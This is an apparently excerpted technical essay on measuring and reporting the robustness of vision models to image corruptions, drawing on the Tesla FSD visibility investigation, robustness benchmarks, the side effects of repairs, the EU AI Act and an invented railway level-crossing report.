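Evaluators of real accidents seldom have this kind of data. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises, and relies on cameras alone. The investigation began in October 2024 after four crash reports. In one of these crashes, a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

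In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that may be related. The alleged defect is that the system fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and fails to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

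Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions, and some of the answers would help to distinguish one condition from another. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many images of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to develop its detection software, and how often that software missed poor visibility or raised a false alarm. The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA gave Tesla more time for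 some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, lists no recall resulting from the investigation.

### What nine crashes can show

The nine crashes are good evidence that FSD can fail in poor visibility without giving the driver a useful warning. They also justify testing the system in glare, fog and dust. A regulator can require a better warning without knowing which of these is dominant, because the same warning should work in all of them.

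NHTSA was looking for crashes in poor visibility, so the nine it found cannot show what share of FSD's failures poor visibility causes. To estimate that share, an investigator would need a sample of all FSD crashes, including those on clear days.

The nine crashes also do not show which condition is the most dangerous, and NHTSA's summaries do not break them down by condition. Suppose five happened in glare, two in fog and two in dust. If cars drive 10 per cent of their miles in glare and 0.5 per cent in fog, the crash rate per mile is eight times as high in fog, even though more crashes happened in glare. If they drive 4 per cent of their miles in fog, the two rates are equal. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility, so even a full answer would not show how many miles the cars drove in each condition.

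The numbers are also too small for a precise rate. If crashes occur independently, a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over the same mileage. This range accounts only for chance and assumes investigators found every crash.

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The gaps may also be uneven, because a car that fails to recognise fog is unlikely to record it. A search of the logs for poor visibility could therefore miss the crashes that matter most. NHTSA tries to avoid this by including in its definition conditions that investigators identify afterwards or that customers allege.

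The definition also limits the count to conditions that the car "cannot clear", and NHTSA notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may deal with darkness. Even with a definition, some crashes are hard to classify. In the October 2026 crash, a Tesla hit a police car at a scene with flares and flashing emergency lights, and the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that the lights had impaired the cameras. Outsiders can do little to check such judgments. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's investigation page are completely redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction.

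Several conditions can affect the same camera at once. Low sun is worse when dust in the air or dirt on the windscreen scatters the light, and morning fog often coincides with a low sun. If a car crashes in sunlit dust, neither the sun nor the dust alone may have been enough to cause the crash. Recording it only under "glare" or "dust" hides this, and recording it under both counts the crash twice in the total.

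For a single crash, engineers could digitally remove the glare or the dust from the recorded video, replay it through the same version of the software, and see whether the system detects the vehicle ahead. They would have to test each removal separately and both together. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the video and vehicle logs this test would need. But the result would depend on how closely the edited video matches what the camera would have recorded without the glare or the dust, and there is no clear recording of the same moment to check it against.

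## Deciding what to report and what to repair

By the end of an evaluation, the railway has accuracy figures for every corruption at every severity, more than one ranking, and estimates of how often each condition occurs. The safety manager who has to approve the system may read only one page of this. The simplest way to open that page is to name the worst shift and the drop in accuracy it causes. This can be useful, but it omits information that affects both the approval and later repairs.

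### Should the first page name one worst shift?

The usual alternative is an average, which can hide a dangerous failure. Drenkow and colleagues point out in their review that a model can perform well on average while mishandling rare but important imaging conditions. Averaging over corruptions can hide failures too. SqueezeNet, a small network that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, has a mean Corruption Error of 104.4, only slightly worse than AlexNet's, which is 100 by definition. SqueezeNet scores between 97 and 109 on 14 of the 15 corruptions but 134 on JPEG compression, which means it gets about 81 per cent of the compressed images wrong, compared with 61 per cent for AlexNet. A railway whose cameras send compressed video over a slow link would need to know this.

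However, the largest drop depends on which corruptions the evaluator tested and at what severity. Adding low sun to the railway's four corruptions could raise the largest drop but never lower it, so a supplier that tests more conditions tends to report a worse result. A supplier could also lower its average drop by adding mild corruptions. If the railway wants to compare suppliers, it should choose the corruptions and severities itself before anyone runs a test.

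A safety limit is another reason to report one number. Suppose the assessor requires that no listed condition lower accuracy by more than 10 points. She only has to check the largest drop, because if it is within the limit, so are the others. She can't use the average, since drops of 2, 2, 2 and 30 points average 9. The largest drop is enough to decide whether the system passes, although she should allow for sampling error by checking the upper end of the interval around each drop. It is less helpful if the system fails and she has to restrict its use. To decide when trains should slow down, she needs to know the visibility at which the model becomes unreliable in fog and, separately, the wind speed at which the mast shakes too much.

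People also remember a single name better than a table, but that helps only if the name leads them to the right action. On the railway's test grid, motion blur led the runner-up by 10 points, so naming it alone would be reasonable. But in expected errors it led fog by only 61 to 50, well within the uncertainty about how often gales occur. "Motion blur and fog" is almost as easy to remember as one name. If the first page names only motion blur, the engineers may stiffen the masts and do nothing about fog, which could be causing just as many errors.

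A reader may also assume that the largest measured drop is the worst that can happen, even though the evaluation tested neither low sun nor combined corruptions. The first page should therefore name the worst shift, any that were nearly as bad, and the most important untested conditions.

### How four benchmarks report the damage

ImageNet-C summarizes each classifier's performance with one average, but Hendrycks and Dietterich also publish the score for each corruption, so readers can see that SqueezeNet has a problem with JPEG compression.

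In VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues add several measures of the worst results, because an average can hide them. The worst-case drop is the largest drop in any of the 133 settings. The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. They also report the largest drop among the 42 corruptions at their low level, and how many of those 42 lower accuracy by no more than one point. The table compares two models on MMBench, with mean drops calculated from the published scores.

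| Measure | Molmo2-8B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.4% | 86.3% |
| Mean drop over all settings | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Worst-case drop | 33.9 points | 30.5 points |
| Severe failures | 6 of 133 settings | 13 of 133 settings |
| Largest drop at the low level | 6.3 points | 10.8 points |
| Low-level corruptions costing one point or less | 38 of 42 | 27 of 42 |

Molmo2-8B has the largest worst-case drop of the nine main models, although its mean drop is only 2.1 points. It is the more robust of the two by every measure in the table except worst-case drop. Its worst drop comes from upsampling, which often happens in the software that prepares an image for the model. An engineer who controls that software may be able to avoid upsampling, which would make Molmo2-8B the better choice. To work this out, she needs the name of the corruption and the number of other severe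 failures as well as the worst-case drop.

The severe-failure rate has weaknesses too. Its threshold is relative, so a severe failure for Gemma means losing 8.5 points on MMBench but only 3.3 on MMMU-Pro, where its clean accuracy is much lower. The rate also depends on how many settings are tested. Adding 133 harmless ones would halve every model's rate, so publishing the number of severe failures and naming them is safer.

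Two benchmarks from 2026 go further, although neither tests vision. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, tested models that use past sensor readings to forecast quantities such as air pollution or the power output of a wind turbine. They simulated eight faults, including drift, noise and missing data. For each fault p, they divide the model's average squared error under the fault by its error on clean readings, and they report the largest of these ratios:

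worst-scenario degradation = maxₚ (error under fault p / clean error)

They take the maximum so that a low average cannot hide a severe failure under one fault. They also publish the clean error and the error under the worst fault, because a poor model can still have a low ratio. On a road traffic dataset, a simple method that repeats the previous day's readings had a ratio of only 1.21, but its clean error was 1.27, nearly three times that of the best model, PatchTST (0.45).

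Two models' worst errors may come from different faults, so a buyer choosing a camera system for a foggy valley needs to see how every candidate performs in fog, even if fog is not the worst condition for any of them. The worst fault can also change with the task. On data from an electricity transformer, the worst fault for all seven forecasting methods was a stuck sensor or missing data when they forecast every reading 96 hours ahead. When they forecast only the oil temperature, the worst fault was one that distorts the values, such as noise or drift.

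*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tests models that estimate a quantity nobody measures directly, such as a racing car's tyre temperature, from other sensors. It reports the average error under faults, the ratio of that error to the error on clean data, and the crossing severity. The tests corrupt one sensor at a time in 20 steps of severity from 0.05 to 1. The crossing severity is the lowest step at which some fault in a single sensor makes the model no better than always guessing the average of the training data.

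This measure can reveal failures that averages hide. On the tyre data, faults raised the error of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, by an average of 19 per cent, but at least one fault made it no better than the constant guess even at the mildest of the 20 steps. An operator could use the step at which a fault does this to decide when to ignore a model's output, but would need to know it for each fault, not only for the first to make the model useless.

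The railway would have to choose its baseline carefully. If one image in 10,000 shows an obstruction, a program that always answers "clear" is right 99.99 per cent of the time. Compared with that baseline on accuracy, the model would look useless even in perfect weather. A better test is whether the model raises the alarm more often when something is on the track than when nothing is, because once the two rates are equal, the alarm carries no information.

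### Training on the named corruption

When evaluators report noise as the dominant shift, an obvious repair is to train the model on noisy images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) examined how this affects performance on other corruptions. They trained one image classifier normally and another with random noise added to the training images, then tested both on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those in ImageNet-C to very small images.

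| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary training (%) | Accuracy after training with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 |

Before the repair, impulse noise was the worst corruption, lowering accuracy by 42.0 points. The repair cut that drop to 10.6 points, but the drop from the contrast corruption rose from 14.0 to 36.7, making contrast the new worst. A developer who retested only noise would have reported a success, and the 5.6-point rise in average accuracy would have reassured her. The mean Corruption Error, with the original model as the baseline, improved only from 100 to 98 because errors in fog had almost tripled.

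The explanation that Yin and colleagues propose uses spatial frequency. An image can be broken down into wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes of brightness across the picture, and high frequencies are fine detail such as texture. To see where a corruption C acts, they take the difference between the corrupted and the clean image, C(X) − X, keep only its high-frequency part with a filter H, and calculate the share of the energy that remains:

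high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

Noise mostly alters an image's fine detail, while fog and lower contrast mostly alter its gradual changes of brightness. Training with noise teaches a model to ignore fine detail and rely more on those gradual changes. Yin and colleagues tested this directly by adding disturbances of a fixed size at only the lowest frequencies. The model trained with noise made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary model.

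Frequency does not predict every side effect, though. Yin and colleagues trained a model with random noise that had the same frequency profile as fog. This should have improved accuracy in fog, but accuracy fell from 94 to 81 per cent at the middle severity and from 74 to 46 per cent at the highest. They suggest that a model can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than low frequencies, where natural images carry most of their information. A developer has to measure the side effects of a repair, because even a good theory can fail to predict them.

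A repair for one corruption can also do almost nothing for another that looks very similar. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared networks with people at sorting objects into 16 categories. Networks trained on one distortion outperformed people on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Even a network trained on eight distortions, with one of these two kinds of noise left out, reached only 11 to 14 per cent accuracy on the missing kind. A network trained on that kind scored above 70 per cent, and guessing would score about 6 per cent.

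### Newer repairs

Training methods have improved since then, and repairs no longer have to involve such large sacrifices. In *A Fourier Perspective*, AutoAugment, which alters images in more varied ways, already improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) shows that even extra noise need not harm performance on clean images. Adding Gaussian noise to AugMix training lowered the clean error from 17.8 to 17.5 per cent and the average error under corruption from 62.4 to 60.8, with an improvement at each of five severities. These averages do not show whether accuracy fell on a single corruption, such as fog. The training schedule in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), modelled on how human eyesight develops, improved robustness to most types of corruption,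 including several kinds of noise, blur and weather, but slightly increased errors on clean images.

Repairing a model for one corruption can also change its robustness to others. *AR2* (2025) describes a method for repairing an image classifier for a chosen corruption. Its ImageNet-C results cover 210 pairings of a repaired model with a corruption it wasn't repaired for. Robustness stayed the same or improved in 138 of these and fell in the other 72, about a third. The count doesn't show how large the losses were, and some may have been trivial. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) studies training on images altered in several ways to make the model fail. Training on JPEG compression did the most damage to robustness against the other alterations, while training on patterns made with Gabor filters helped against many of them. These alterations are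 attacks, so the results may not carry over to ordinary compression. They do suggest that a developer with several weaknesses to repair should consider which repairs would also help with the others, rather than automatically starting with the worst corruption.

A repair can also change which condition is worst. Brandt and colleagues applied three repair methods to a model called TST. Before the repairs, its worst fault was a sensor stuck at one value. After two of the three, it was noise. All three increased the average error on clean data.

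One of their results shows how a ratio can make a harmful repair look successful. On heart-rate data, a repair called F2F reduced the ratio of TST's average error under faults to its clean error from 1.82 to 1.52, even though the error under faults rose from 12.5 to 23.5 beats per minute. The ratio fell only because the clean error more than doubled, from about 6.9 to 15.5. Windmann and colleagues found a different trade-off with RevIN, which rescales each stretch of input. It lowered the clean error on two of their four datasets but increased the worst-scenario degradation on all four.

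The railway could also protect against mud without retraining, which would avoid creating new weaknesses in fog. Brandt and colleagues tested a method called ISensD, which blanks out whole sensors at random during training. They then assumed that a separate detector recognises a faulty sensor and replaces its readings with their usual average. With this detector, ISensD's error averaged only 3.4 per cent above its clean error. The railway has just one camera, so it can't replace a muddy picture in this way, but it could install a second camera and a monitor that detects when mud has covered the first.

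### Testing a repaired model

After any retraining, the developer should repeat the sweep with the original corruptions, severities and images, and compare the old and new models on every corruption. She should also rerun the tests of combined conditions.

The railway then has to recalculate the expected errors. Suppose retraining the crossing model on blurred images reduces the errors from motion blur from 61 to 20 per 10,000 images, but raises the drop at each level of fog by about 70 per cent. The mean drop in fog then rises from 7 to 12 points, and the errors from fog rise from 50 to 86. The total for the two conditions falls only from 111 to 106, even though the repair removed two thirds of the errors from the dominant shift.

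A second sweep with the same list can still give too favourable a result, because the model may have learned the corruptions in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions for this reason, and ask researchers who do to state it clearly. They also provide four extra corruptions for checking a model during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. *BIRD* (2025), a study of transferring robustness from one model to another, uses these four as a held-out set. The first model learns to handle the usual corruptions, and the second is tested on the extra four.

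A held-out test is more informative when its corruptions differ more from those in training. Speckle noise resembles shot noise, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur, so a good score on them is weaker evidence than a good score on spatter. Yin and colleagues trained models on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions they could generate except one, then tested them on the missing one. For 13 omissions, accuracy was between 85 and 95 per cent, far better than the 11 to 14 per cent that Geirhos and colleagues found. This is probably partly because similar corruptions remained in the training set. When impulse noise was left out, for example, the models still trained on shot noise and speckle noise. But training on salt-and-pepper noise did not prepare a network for similar-looking uniform noise, so a developer can't judge by eye which corruptions are similar enough to help.

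Holding out a whole family of corruptions is therefore better than holding out a single member. Windmann and colleagues score models on eight faults and train them on seven others. Training on the seven consistently reduced the worst-scenario degradation on the traffic data, but on two other datasets, whether it helped or hurt depended on the random seed. If they had trained on the eight scored faults, the gains might have looked far more dependable than they were.

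If the developer tries 20 training recipes and keeps the one that scores best on spatter, that score will probably overstate how well the recipe works, an effect known as the winner's curse. She would need another set of images for the final test, preferably including real footage from the crossing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Providers can achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so a second camera could count towards compliance.

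Article 15 does not list corruptions, set a maximum drop in performance, or require anyone to name a dominant shift. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks, whose development the European Commission is to encourage. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe the level of accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A provider would struggle to meet that duty by reporting only the worst shift, because fog and low sun are both foreseeable.

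These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain safety components in critical infrastructure. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and railway equipment approved under their own safety laws, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when making new rules under those laws. A level crossing belongs to both a road and a railway, so the railway would need legal advice on which rules cover its camera.

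### A model report

The report below continues the invented level crossing example. It fits on one page and gives the safety manager enough detail to question the headline.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test images | 2,000 images from 40 clips filmed at this crossing, half of them with an obstruction on the track. Clean accuracy: 94%. |
| Measure | Accuracy drop in percentage points, averaged equally over five severities. |
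| Corruptions and severities | Motion blur: smears of 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32 pixels. Low contrast: fog with visibility of 1,000, 500, 300, 200 and 100 metres. Noise: standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Occlusion: mud over 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the window. All applied at full camera resolution, before resizing. |
| Largest drop | Motion blur: 22 points (95% interval 18 to 26, from resampling whole clips). |
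| Runner-up | Occlusion: 12 points. The gap is 10 points (95% interval 6 to 14). Noise: 9 points. Low contrast: 7 points. |
| Result at equal strength | When viewers judge the images equally degraded, noise comes first with 18 points and motion blur second with 10. |
| Error direction | Motion blur raises the share of obstructions missed from 7 to 45%, and the false alarm rate from 5 to 11%. Low contrast raises them to 19% and 7%. |
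| Most severe blur | With a 32-pixel smear, the model raises the alarm for 24% of obstructed images and 16% of clear ones, so the warning is almost worthless. |
| Exposure | Low contrast 20%, noise 3%, motion blur 2% (95% interval 0.5 to 5%, from four gales in one year), occlusion 1%. |
| Expected extra misses per 10,000 images with an obstruction | Motion blur: 105 (29 to 269, allowing only for the uncertain number of gales). Low contrast: 86. The data do not show which is higher. |
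| Combined conditions | At one moderate strength, noise lowers accuracy by 5 points in clear air and by 18 in fog. |
| Untested conditions | Low sun, snow, raindrops on the window, lost video frames, and real fog compared with simulated fog. |

The expected misses account for how often each severity occurs. They are based on the assumption that the ratio of misses to false alarms caused by a condition is the same at every severity. The railway could check this assumption using its saved outputs.

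The railway could begin its report with a sentence for readers who will remember only one: "Motion blur caused the largest average drop of the four corruptions we tested, mostly through missed obstructions, but fog may cause as many misses in use because it is ten times as common, and we have not tested low sun."
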